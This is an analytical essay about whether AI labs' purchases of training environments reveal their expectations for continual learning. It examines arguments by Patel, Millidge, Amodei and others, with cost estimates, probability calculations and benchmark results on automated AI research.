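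These terms keep labs from training on some of the best material for learning on the job. When an accountant closes a company's books with Claude and corrects it several times, those corrections could help a model get better at accounting. Under the standard terms, they can go into Claude's memory for that accountant, but Anthropic can't use them to train the next version.

Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, expects labs to pressure businesses to allow training on their sessions. If models start to improve mainly through use, labs might offer discounts to firms that agree, or withhold the best models from firms that refuse. He also expects customers to find it harder to switch models. A programmer can now start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code, but if one model's weights held months of experience, switching would be like replacing an experienced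 employee with a new one. Both predictions are plausible, but they describe a kind of product that the labs don't yet sell.

Even where users consent, labs have reasons not to update a general chatbot as rapidly as Cursor updates its model. Transformer points out that malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if it changed with every piece of feedback. Programmers' feedback is harder to corrupt because they have little to gain from accepting bad code. Still, Patel worries that users could plant hidden flaws in any model that combines what it learns from all of them.

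### Weights for one customer

A business can already get a model with its own weights if it runs the training. Google's Vertex AI lets customers tune Gemini with LoRA, a common type of adapter. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would take far too many notes to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Fireworks also trains models for many customers. In these cases, engineers collect examples or build a grader, run the training, and test the result. The model doesn't keep improving just because employees use it.

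The startup Engram wants to make the process continuous. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram's plan to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. Engram's founders imagine everyone having a model that is always training. This is very close to what Patel says is missing, but it is still a goal, and the laboratory results suggest that it will be hard to achieve without the model losing earlier abilities.

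Running the finished model could also be expensive. Serving is cheaper when one set of weights produces tokens for many sessions at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sessions to make full use of the hardware. A large company might have enough employees and agents for that. One person with a private set of weights might use the hardware at a hundredth of its normal efficiency, or worse.

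Adapters largely avoid this cost, because thousands of customers can share the main weights and each adds only a small file. Private models could become cheap if adapters can store what an employee learns in six months. If those lessons require changes throughout the model, big companies are likely to get private models long before individuals do.

### The 2026 forecasts

Douglas made his prediction about continual learning on the *No Priors* podcast, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). With less than four weeks of 2026 left, whether he was right depends on what he meant by solving the problem "in a satisfying way".

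No leading lab, including Douglas's employer, Anthropic, has released a general-purpose model whose weights keep improving from an individual customer's work. If the forecast was about such a product, it has almost certainly failed. Patel was still writing about continual learning as something to come when he published his predictions in August 2026.

Deployed models seem to learn more on the job if notes and long contexts count as learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that the two together would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", and the spread of memory features fits that forecast well. But the problem does not seem solved, since Claude Sonnet 5 still often failed at recurring cases in the simulated bank.

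A lab might also have solved the problem without releasing the result. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February but didn't release it to the public until June. A method that first worked this autumn could still be secret. Outsiders can't rule this out, but they can't count it as a success for the forecast either. If such a product appeared in 2027, Douglas would have been wrong about the year but much closer than people who expected it to take a decade.

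When he spoke, some published research gave reason for optimism. Google had described a design called Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. In November 2025 it published Nested Learning, which takes ideas from the brain and attracted a lot of attention from researchers. But these were research results, and a good method can take years to become a reliable product.

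Amodei's remark that continual learning may be easier than it seems was more cautious than Transformer's quotation of it. He said there was "maybe some evidence" for this view, and Transformer leaves out the "maybe". Transformer also dates the remark to August 2025, but the interview came out on July 30, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). Amodei didn't say what the evidence was. He also gave no date, so the lack of a product in 2026 doesn't prove him wrong.

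He did suggest some ways it might happen, including much longer contexts. He said there was no reason in principle that a model couldn't accept 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, and that the difficulty was in running one. Anthropic's current limit of a million tokens is less than a hundredth of that.

Another was to train models in two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns during a single episode, such as one long task. In the outer loop, training across many episodes makes it better at learning within an episode. The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this idea. But the model starts each new game with the same weights, so success there doesn't show that it can accumulate skill over months of work.

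Amodei also pointed out that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but turned out to need only RL and room for the model to write down its thoughts. That is a fair reason not to assume that continual learning needs a completely new kind of model. It's a weaker reason to expect a solution soon, because models could improve at reasoning by practicing on problems with known answers, and it is much harder to check what a model should have learned from six months in an office.

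## The argument that buying environments shows weak expected learning

Patel treats labs' spending on environments as better evidence of what they expect than anything their staff say about automation.

### Patel's argument

Patel made the argument in his December 2025 essay. Written out in steps, including a fifth that he left unstated, it goes like this:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, or they won't.
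2. If they will, training them in narrow skills before release is pointless.
3. If they won't, human-level AI is not near.
4. Labs are investing heavily in training narrow skills.
5. Labs wouldn't invest heavily in something they expected to be pointless.
6. So labs expect models to go on learning poorly on the job, which means that human-level AI is not near by their own reckoning.

Patel writes only that the labs' actions "hint at" such a view. He also sets a high standard for human-level AI, which would have to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

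He supports the argument mainly by comparing models with people, who don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work. He also points out that a person can learn to operate an existing robot by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware must already be good enough for a lot of useful work. But no model learns that easily, so companies have to visit a thousand homes to collect examples of folding laundry. These comparisons show that today's models learn slowly, which hardly anyone disputes, but they are weaker evidence about what labs expect of their models in two years.

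Patel anticipates the reply that labs need this clumsy training only to build an automated AI researcher, because millions of copies of it could work out how to make models learn properly. He finds this very implausible, since people have worked on the problem for most of a century and the automated researchers would lack learning abilities that children have. He adds that automating a researcher like OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever doesn't require teaching a model a consultant's PowerPoint skills.

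The PowerPoint argument is weaker because labs want more than automated research. They also sell office products, and Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) lists automating white-collar work as a separate goal. A lab could buy slide-making tasks for that goal while expecting its coding models to automate research.

### Millidge's comparison with expert systems

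Patel drew part of his case from Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that forecasters credit better algorithms with gains that come from better data. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, mainly because its training data contains so much maths, code and exam-style material. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth.

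Labs pay experts for worked examples and practice environments to train models. Millidge thinks this resembles the era of expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s whose builders interviewed specialists and wrote down their rules by hand. Because the current approach takes so much effort, he suspects that models "still lack the critical core of learning" that human-level AI would need. Covering every human skill this way would also be slow and extremely expensive.

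This moved him only slightly towards longer timelines, and he admitted that he had no detailed evidence. He proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, with the same amount of compute, to see whether the change in design or the change in data mattered more.

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a similar experiment, which combined models ranging from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo 2 with datasets ranging from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to a much larger and better-filtered one from 2025. The data mattered more than the model. That supports Millidge on pretraining, but the experiment didn't cover training environments. Better data also helps good learners, so gains from it don't necessarily show that a model learns poorly.

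The amount of data models need is stronger evidence that they learn weakly. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even if pretraining makes up for evolution, as Amodei suggests, Patel points out that this wouldn't explain why a trained model needs so many examples for each additional skill, when an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. Making the models bigger wouldn't help enough either. He calculates, using a published formula for how pretraining improves with size and data, that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed for the same result only about tenfold.

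This is good evidence that models learn inefficiently when training changes their weights. It is weaker evidence about how they learn from context, where one correction can be enough.

The comparison with expert systems is also imperfect, because a hand-written rule about expense claims did nothing for a program that handled invoices, whereas practice in one environment often helps somewhat in another. Millidge seemed more optimistic about this kind of transfer by September 2026. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he imagined a future in which AI excels at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but never really generalises beyond it. He called this unlikely, because researchers already see RL generalising in practice. He didn't withdraw his older argument, and he still named a failure to solve continual learning as one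 thing that could hold AI back. But he now expects more than the skill-by-skill coverage described in his 2025 post.

### Learning by degrees

Models will either learn on the job soon or they won't, so in a strict sense Patel's two options cover everything. The trouble is that the consequences he attaches to them follow only in the extreme cases. A model could learn a lot at work without learning as well as a person:

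| What a model can learn on the job | Is practice before release pointless? | Is human-level AI far off? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that outlasts the session | No | Probably |
| Facts and rules, but not judgement | No | Hard to say |
| A new program, after a week of an expert's corrections | Usually not | Hard to say |
| Any skill, as fast as a good employee, with every copy sharing the result | Mostly | Probably not |

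Today's products are around the second row, and a lab could reasonably expect them to reach the third in a year or two. That lab would believe that models will soon learn on the job, and it would still have reason to train them in Excel first.

Patel's forecast also belongs in the middle of the table. He wrote that continual learning won't be solved all at once, that labs would probably release something under that name in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. This is consistent with his argument, since he was criticising people with shorter timelines. But a lab that agreed with his forecast could expect both partial learning fairly soon and years of use from its environments.

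Some researchers expect no obvious moment at which continual learning is solved. According to 张's Chinese summary of the September discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge and the other two guests think the gap between releases will shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

A shared model that is updated hourly could arrive well before a model that learns one company's habits. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, another guest, said that a model loses general abilities after hundreds of small updates for a single company, whether the updates use imitation or self-distillation. 张 reports that RL preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

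The claim that human-level AI is far off without learning on the job is also open to dispute. If the standard is automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, Patel is probably right that models need to learn much better than they do now. But AI could have enormous effects before meeting that standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes, thinks models stuck at roughly their January 2026 level, with no continual learning, would still have a "transformational impact". Patel, by contrast, guessed in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that if progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

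Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* challenges the claim more directly. It accepts that a shortage of data would slow the early stages of AI improving its own software, but argues that each step could still be faster than the one before, and that AI would then quickly automate most economic work. If that is right, human-level AI could be near even if models start out learning poorly on the job. Patel's doubts about automated researchers apply here, and labs' spending on Excel training environments can't settle the disagreement.

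### When it pays to train once for everyone

Even if models become good at learning on the job, training them before release could still be cheaper than having each customer's model learn the same thing separately. Patel raised this objection himself, and a rough calculation shows that the comparison depends heavily on the number of customers.

Take a copy of a business program that costs $300,000, with 500 tasks at $1,000 each and $2,400 of compute per task:

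$300,000 + 500 × ($1,000 + $2,400) = $2.0 million

Now assume that a customer's model could learn the same skill on the job for $50. The lab's training costs less if more than 40,000 customers need the skill, because $2.0 million / $50 = 40,000. The $50 is only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Cost of learning on the job, per customer | Customers needed for central training to pay |
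|---|---|
| $5 | 400,000 |
| $50 | 40,000 |
| $500 | 4,000 |
| $5,000 | 400 |

The true cost could easily exceed $50. If an accountant earns $50 an hour, one hour spent correcting the model would cost that much, and the customer would also have to pay for any mistakes nobody caught.

New versions of the model make central training more expensive. The lab would pay for the copy and the tasks only once, at $800,000, but it might have to spend the other $1.2 million on compute again for each version. Four versions would bring the total to $5.6 million. If customers' models learned through notes that carried over to new versions, central training would then need 112,000 customers to break even.

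Even that number is small for a common program. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel himself accepted that labs can train models very inefficiently and still profit, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. Over one billion sessions, $2.0 million comes to a fifth of a cent per session.

An environment can also pay for itself before models learn on the job. If this one brought in an extra $500,000 a month, the lab would recover the $2.0 million in four months. Even a lab certain that its models would learn perfectly in eighteen months should still buy it. The purchase would be a waste only if that learning arrived within about four months.

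The argument that the training is pointless is strongest if models can share what they learn. Patel expects future AI workers to copy and merge their knowledge, and Millidge suggested to him that agents might do jobs and then bring their lessons back to a central model. If one customer's agent could learn a program for $50 and pass the skill to everyone, a lab would be foolish to spend $2.0 million teaching it in advance. But labs would need permission to share lessons from business customers, which their standard terms don't give them. They would also need a model that learns very well on the job, and a way to remove a firm's private information from lessons useful to others.

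### Knowledge that belongs to one firm

Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once on common tools such as browsers and terminals. But he argues that people underestimate how much of a job depends on knowledge specific to one company or situation, and training a model on that knowledge would not serve many customers.

Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have some other small task next week. Building a separate training process for each task wouldn't be worth the effort,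 whereas a human colleague could learn from a short explanation.

The costs support his argument. Suppose an AI lab made only 50 tasks for one laboratory's slides and didn't have to build any software. At the same $3,400 per task, central training would cost $170,000. If the model could learn at work for $50, central training would cost 3,400 times as much. Even at $5,000, learning at work would be far cheaper, because the cost of central training couldn't be spread across other customers.

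This is a good argument that environments alone won't automate most jobs. It doesn't show that environments are pointless, because most jobs combine shared skills with local knowledge. A bookkeeper uses accounting rules and software that thousands of firms have in common, and also knows that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. A lab could buy training for the shared part whether it expected strong or weak learning on the job. If learning were weak, the lab would have no good way to teach the model about the supplier, which a strong learner could pick up from experience. An outsider who saw a lab buy a copy of the accounting software therefore couldn't tell how much learning on the job it expected.

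Purchases of environments for very narrow tasks might be more informative. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that sells training data and environments at about $10 billion and says labs buy environments by the thousands. To show how finely the industry divides the economy, it gives the example of hiring an expert in cross-border leveraged buyouts, in which an investor buys a foreign company largely with borrowed money. Far fewer than 40,000 firms do these buyouts. But correcting a beginner's mistakes in one would cost much more than $50, and at $5,000 per customer, 400 firms would be enough. So even this purchase could make sense to a lab that expected good learning on the job.

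The argument depends heavily on how much work is specific to one firm, which none of these writers measures. Patel says this varies by occupation. He thinks software engineering often requires people to deal with unfamiliar problems, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

### Competence before experience

By June 2026, Patel, like Cassano at Cursor, saw practice in training environments before release as a way to make a model "at least competent enough to start getting some real-world experience". Patel had left this role out of his earlier argument.

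Suppose, for example, that a customer gives up on a model if its first three attempts fail. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, about 94% of customers will leave before they see it succeed (0.98³ ≈ 0.94). If it succeeds 60% of the time, only about 6% will (0.4³ ≈ 0.06). The better model gets far more experience, and more of that experience includes successes it can learn from. Practice before release would then be useful *because* the model could learn afterwards, which is the opposite of what the December argument assumed.

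Patel therefore thinks that by late 2027, models could be improving mainly through experience after release. In his sketch, a model works alongside someone for a week, and the person gives the result a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the underlying model absorbs what was learned that week, perhaps by self-distillation. It gets better at work similar to what it has already practised, then at work similar to that.

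This forecast is compatible with the five to ten years he gave in December, though it sounds much sooner, because learning after release could become the main source of improvement well before it works as well as human learning. He also kept much of his earlier view, including that a shared training run can't contain what a model needs to know about each company. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who gets endless case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship.

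The December argument is weaker if the general skill that labs hope to produce through varied practice includes learning quickly. The environments would then be how models become good at learning on the job, and buying them would be a sign of *high* expectations, though labs could sincerely hold those expectations and be wrong. Patel regards it as an open question whether RL generalises that well. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reported in August 2026 that labs had put great effort into making RL generalise beyond tasks with easily checked answers, but that this did not yet seem to have produced huge gains. It also found that models' judgement was still worse than an intern's in many parts of software engineering.

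In Patel's idea of "dreaming", a deployed model would build a simulation of its user's work and practise in it, changing its weights as it went. He mentions EfficientZero, a system that would probably have beaten a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had two hours of real play, partly because it played dozens of simulated moves for each real one. Simulating an office is much harder than simulating an Atari game, and Patel calls the idea speculative. But if it worked, learning on the job could make training environments more common. No one would have to pay people to build them, so an environment for one laboratory's slides might become affordable.

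### From spending to belief

Even if training before release were useless to a strong learner, buying an environment wouldn't prove that the buyer expected weak learning. The strength of the evidence for an outsider depends on how often firms that expect weak learning would buy, compared with firms that expect strong learning. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

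Suppose an outsider starts with even odds on whether a lab expects strong learning on the job. Firms that do would buy environments with probability 0.8, perhaps because many customers use the same software. Other firms would buy with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability after seeing new evidence, gives:

P(expects strong learning | buys) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

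The purchase hardly matters, because almost every firm would have made it. Patel's argument needs firms that expect strong learning to buy much less often. If they would buy with a probability of only 0.2, the result becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

and the purchase is fairly strong evidence for Patel. The break-even calculation makes a number near 0.8 more plausible for widely used software. For a skill that only a handful of customers need, and that a model could learn cheaply at work, 0.2 might be closer.

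Labs are also uncertain about how well models will learn, so they may buy environments they will probably never need. Suppose an environment costs $2 million and will be worth $10 million if models continue to learn poorly, but nothing if they soon learn well. A lab that put the chance of good learning at 70% would expect the environment to be worth 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million, and should buy it. Buying would make sense whenever the lab put that chance below 80%. A purchase under these conditions therefore shows only that the lab sees at least a one-in-five chance of weak learning, not that it expects weak learning.

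Labs' public statements should also count as evidence. Amodei has suggested that continual learning may be easier than it seems, and Douglas predicted a solution within a year. Such statements are easy to make, and companies benefit from sounding optimistic. Suppose, again for illustration, that firms expecting strong learning are twice as likely as others to make them. If we treat the statements and the purchases as independent evidence, the 46% rises to 63%, and the 17% to 30%. So fairly weak evidence from public statements could outweigh the purchases in the first calculation but not in the second.

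The sellers' opinions don't settle whether labs buy environments because they expect little learning on the job. Chetan Rane, who is in charge of environments at Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are "fundamental limitations" (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). He was describing RL, not what his customers expect of learning on the job, and weak generalisation is good for his business. He also said that labs were increasingly choosing different markets, with some concentrating on coding and others on business or consumer products. A lab may also buy environments, then, because it wants its next model to be good at the work it plans to sell.

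The total a lab spends is therefore less useful evidence than which environments it buys and when. A lab that expected good generalisation would have little reason to keep buying copies of nearly identical expense programs once its model could use a few of them. If it kept buying after new copies had stopped improving the model's results on unfamiliar programs, that would be better evidence that it expected weak generalisation. Outsiders rarely see purchases in that much detail.

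### Whether training before release is the wrong design

Some researchers think it is a mistake to stop training a model when it is released. Richard Sutton, who helped found RL, has started a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls labs' reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake". He thinks the phrase "continual learning" is odd, because all learning is continual.

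Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent knows can therefore only be a rough approximation. The best approximation for one place will be wrong in another, so an agent has to keep adjusting to wherever it is. A simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because it is a much smaller world. Sutton points out that he could not have learned what his interviewers were thinking from any synthetic data.

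Javed added that people have to decide what to simulate. If someone wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, like a bat, engineers would have to work out the right training data before the drone could learn. The interviewer objected that several self-driving companies have trained mostly in simulation with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and keep correcting them against real driving, and asked why the agent couldn't do that itself. That's a fair question, but the companies did produce working self-driving cars. Relying on engineers makes simulation expensive, though the expense can be worthwhile for a widely used skill.

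Javed is less opposed to current methods than Sutton's remark about synthetic data suggests. He says labs can do as much pretraining as they like and that post-training is fine too, but he objects that a model stops learning once he starts using it. He counts Cursor's two models as examples of continual learning, but he wants to teach his own version something without competing with 100,000 other users. He and Patel largely agree about that, though Javed thinks the labs need different algorithms to achieve it.

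Oak Lab plans to give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely move when the model learns something new. It also plans to keep adding new, randomly set units to the network, some of which will turn out to be useful. Sutton says this can cure catastrophic forgetting. Javed thinks a lab would have to train a new model from scratch to use it, because the model has to learn how to learn as well as what to know. New designs would probably perform worse at first, and he doubts that big labs with products to sell can accept that. If he is right, a lab might keep buying environments because it is committed to its current method, whatever its staff believe about the alternatives.

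Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, reach a similar conclusion from research on children and animals. They write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" and that AI companies outsource learning to human experts, who choose the data, design the rewards and start again when conditions change. A child decides for itself when to watch, experiment or ask. In the design they propose, one system learns by observing and another by acting, while a third controls what they learn from and when to switch between them.

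This criticism is much more radical than Patel's and has a longer timescale. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners that can handle a broad range of tasks are "probably decades away". If so, labs can use their environments for a very long time before a better learner makes them unnecessary. Investors are also betting billions on alternatives that could learn from a small amount of experience, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, which names LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as the best-known advocate of such designs.

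Dupoux and colleagues would also need simulated environments. They want to imitate evolution by letting an agent learn through a whole simulated lifetime, scoring how well it did, and using the score to improve the starting design of the next agent. Each lifetime produces only one score, so they expect to need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of pieces of experience, which could total a trillion or more. The simulations would have to run faster than real time. They would also have to be varied and unpredictable to teach an agent how to learn, so a copy of Excel with 500 fixed tasks wouldn't be enough.

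## The reasons firms give for building environments

Variety is also the main reason Anthropic gives for its own environments. In their early-2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei why companies teach models to use Slack or a particular programming interface if agents that can learn on the job already exist or soon will. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic, but his answer is first-hand. Most other explanations come from vendors, who hear what labs want but not always why, or from outsiders who infer the reasons from what labs buy.

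### Many kinds of task

Amodei said Anthropic isn't trying to teach every possible skill with RL, just as pretraining doesn't show a model every way of putting words together. The company collects a wide range of tasks "because we want to generalize", he said.

Amodei compares this with the step from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of fiction (fan fiction, as he remembers it), and getting better at predicting that fiction didn't help much with other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from pages linked from Reddit, which covered many subjects, and it began to generalise. He thinks RL is partway through the same change. Labs started with maths contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other kinds of task.

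If he is right, a copy of Excel is like one website in GPT-2's training data. The lab wants it for the variety it adds, and some other complicated program might do nearly as well. This is almost the reverse of Patel's reading, since the environments would be how Anthropic hopes to get generalisation. But it also implies that generalisation is limited today. Buying environments for variety makes most sense if each new kind of task helps a little with the others. A model that generalised perfectly from a dozen environments wouldn't need thousands, and no number would be enough for a model that never generalised.

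The comparison with GPT-2 has some weaknesses. GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of GPT-1, so the variety of its training data wasn't the only change. The web pages it was trained on already existed, whereas somebody has to build each environment. Amodei said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures. He had a little doubt about work that is very hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

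Mechanize's founders had made much the same case in June 2025, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compared the RL of the time to language models before GPT-3, when developers trained a general model and then adjusted it for each narrow task. They wrote that the resulting skills break down outside the situations the model has practised. They expected that training across thousands of diverse environments would instead produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

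Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 maths problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of non-stop work to do them all. For RL to use as much compute as the pretraining of a leading model, a lab would need about a thousand times as much practice, or 6,000 years of tasks. They put the likely order of magnitude at 10,000 years, roughly the human effort that went into the game GTA V.

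Ten thousand years of practice is about 88 million hours. If the average task took a person ten hours, a lab would need 8.8 million tasks. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $1.8 billion and $17.5 billion. Long tasks are harder to write, so the total would probably be near the top of that range.

Barnett and colleagues therefore propose "replication training". A model gets a detailed specification of an existing program, such as an encryption tool with 10,000 lines of code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The grader can run both programs and compare what they do. There is plenty of software to copy, and the work trains a model to read instructions closely, notice its earlier mistakes and stay accurate for a long time. Patel adds that it would produce copies of applications that models could use to practice computer use.

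However, replication tasks are all programming tasks, so even a thousand of them would be much less varied than what Amodei described. In DeepSeek's experiment with invented tools, RL on coding and search alone didn't make its model better at using other tools, which suggests that this variety matters. Barnett and colleagues partly agree, and doubt that replication training would lead to full automation of labour, since a brilliant programmer isn't necessarily good at management or at planning outside software.

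Mechanize sells environments, so one would expect it to think that today's training is too narrow and that labs need far more of it. Still, the experiments on transfer support the claim that training is too narrow. Whether labs need far more of it is less certain, because nobody outside the labs has shown how the benefit of variety grows as the number of environments goes from a thousand to ten thousand.

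Amodei said that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last. If the first tenfold increase in training adds ten points, the next ten points take another tenfold increase. He also seemed to be describing tasks of the kind the model had trained on, not generalisation to other kinds. In his December essay, Patel objected that RL has no well-established public trend like the one for pretraining. He cited an estimate by Toby Ord, pieced together from OpenAI's charts, that RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Ord was working from scarce data on early reasoning models, so I wouldn't rely on the exact number, but the estimate shows how much the case for breadth depends on variety and not just on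 more training.

### Tasks that customers pay for

Anthropic also has to sell its models, and Amodei told Patel that it was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and it wanted to keep growing at that rate. He named computer use as one of the obstacles to deployment, because models have to be reliable enough before companies will give them work. Training models on copies of office programs is an obvious way to make them more reliable at computer use, though Amodei didn't make that connection himself.

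One seller, the founder who expected enterprise workflows to "explode", stated the revenue motive most plainly, telling Barber and Denain that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* gives an outsider's version. It argues that RL and more data clearly work, while learning on the fly does not, and that even if it did, the lessons might be lost when a new model replaced the old one two months later.

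A lab with this motive only has to think that practising a task still gives better results than relying on transfer from other tasks. This was true for the Kimi model that lost nearly ten points on a hacking test without the relevant material. Patel is right that this suggests current models generalise poorly. But a company can want a better spreadsheet product by next spring whatever it expects models to do in 2028.

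If labs bought mainly for variety, they would look for tasks unlike the ones they already had, including some with no commercial use. If they bought mainly for revenue, they would copy the most popular programs and go on adding tasks in the biggest markets. The reported pattern looks like this:

| What labs are reported to use | Would a buyer after variety want it? | Would a buyer after revenue want it? |
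|---|---|---|
| More enterprise workflows | Yes, after years of maths and code | Yes |
| A great deal of coding | Less, since they already have so much | Yes |
| Perhaps less maths | Yes, if maths transfers poorly | Yes, since few customers need contest maths |
| Copies of Slack, Salesforce, Gmail and OneDrive | Partly, since office programs have a lot in common | Yes |
| DeepSeek's 1,827 invented environments | Yes | No, since nobody uses the invented tools |

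The list of copied programs comes from Kourabi and Patel. On the whole, purchases fit the revenue motive somewhat better. So do the partnerships that Barber and Denain mention, such as Anthropic's with the biology software company Benchling and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think the partner companies probably help build environments around their own products, but they don't know the terms of the deals.

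However, outsiders mostly see what vendors sell. DeepSeek used a model to build its invented environments instead of buying them. A lab that wanted variety would probably do the same, and spend its money on the faithful copies that models can't yet make well. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house. The visible market may therefore make the revenue motive look stronger than it is.

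A lab can also have both motives. Every program it copies for commercial reasons adds some variety, and the customers help to pay for it. But the purchases don't support the pure form of Amodei's explanation, in which the particular skill hardly matters. If that were true, a lab would have little reason to pay $300,000 for a close copy of Slack.

### Automating research first

A third explanation is that models learn poorly now, but automated AI researchers will fix that. Patel heard this from people who expect very rapid progress, not from a company explaining why it buys training environments. OpenAI does aim to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Amodei told Patel that removing the obstacles to AI improving AI was one of Anthropic's biggest priorities. But neither OpenAI nor Amodei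 has said that this goal is why labs need environments such as a copy of Excel.

Patel objects that the AI researchers would lack a child's ability to learn, and he compares the plan to the old joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He wrote that in December 2025, and much better evidence about AI researchers has appeared since.

#### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures "experimental research taste", or how well a researcher chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. Its eight open-ended tasks cover subjects such as selecting pretraining data and defending models against hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely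 used for AI, and up to 120 hours overall.

At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, 24 in all, and the best attempt on each became the baseline. The main score compares how much computing each side needed:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a score / computing time the model needed for the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

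Opus 5.5 did this with fixed weights, so during a run that could last five days, it learned from its experiments only through its context and notes. This counts against the broad form of Patel's objection, because a system can lack the kind of lasting learning he cares about and still beat good researchers at an important part of their work.

It's less clear that the same system could solve continual learning. Final scores, which ignore how quickly a model reached them, have improved much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published methods. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% were combinations, 20% were tuned versions of known recipes and 8% modified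 an existing component. It may just be hard to invent something new in forty hours on one chip.

The clean scoring matters more, because a researcher in TasteVal can find out within minutes whether an idea worked, while real research often has no ready-made score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be chance, and the experts had never faced the harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with people. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

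Parts of continual learning can be scored. A researcher can train a small model on a new skill, test what it has forgotten, and try another method the same afternoon. A model as good as Opus 5.5 should be able to try a great many such methods. It takes much longer to find out whether a method still works after six months in an office.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents found a method that didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, which are the ones a lab would want to fix. The agents were looking for ways that a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

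#### Choosing what to work on

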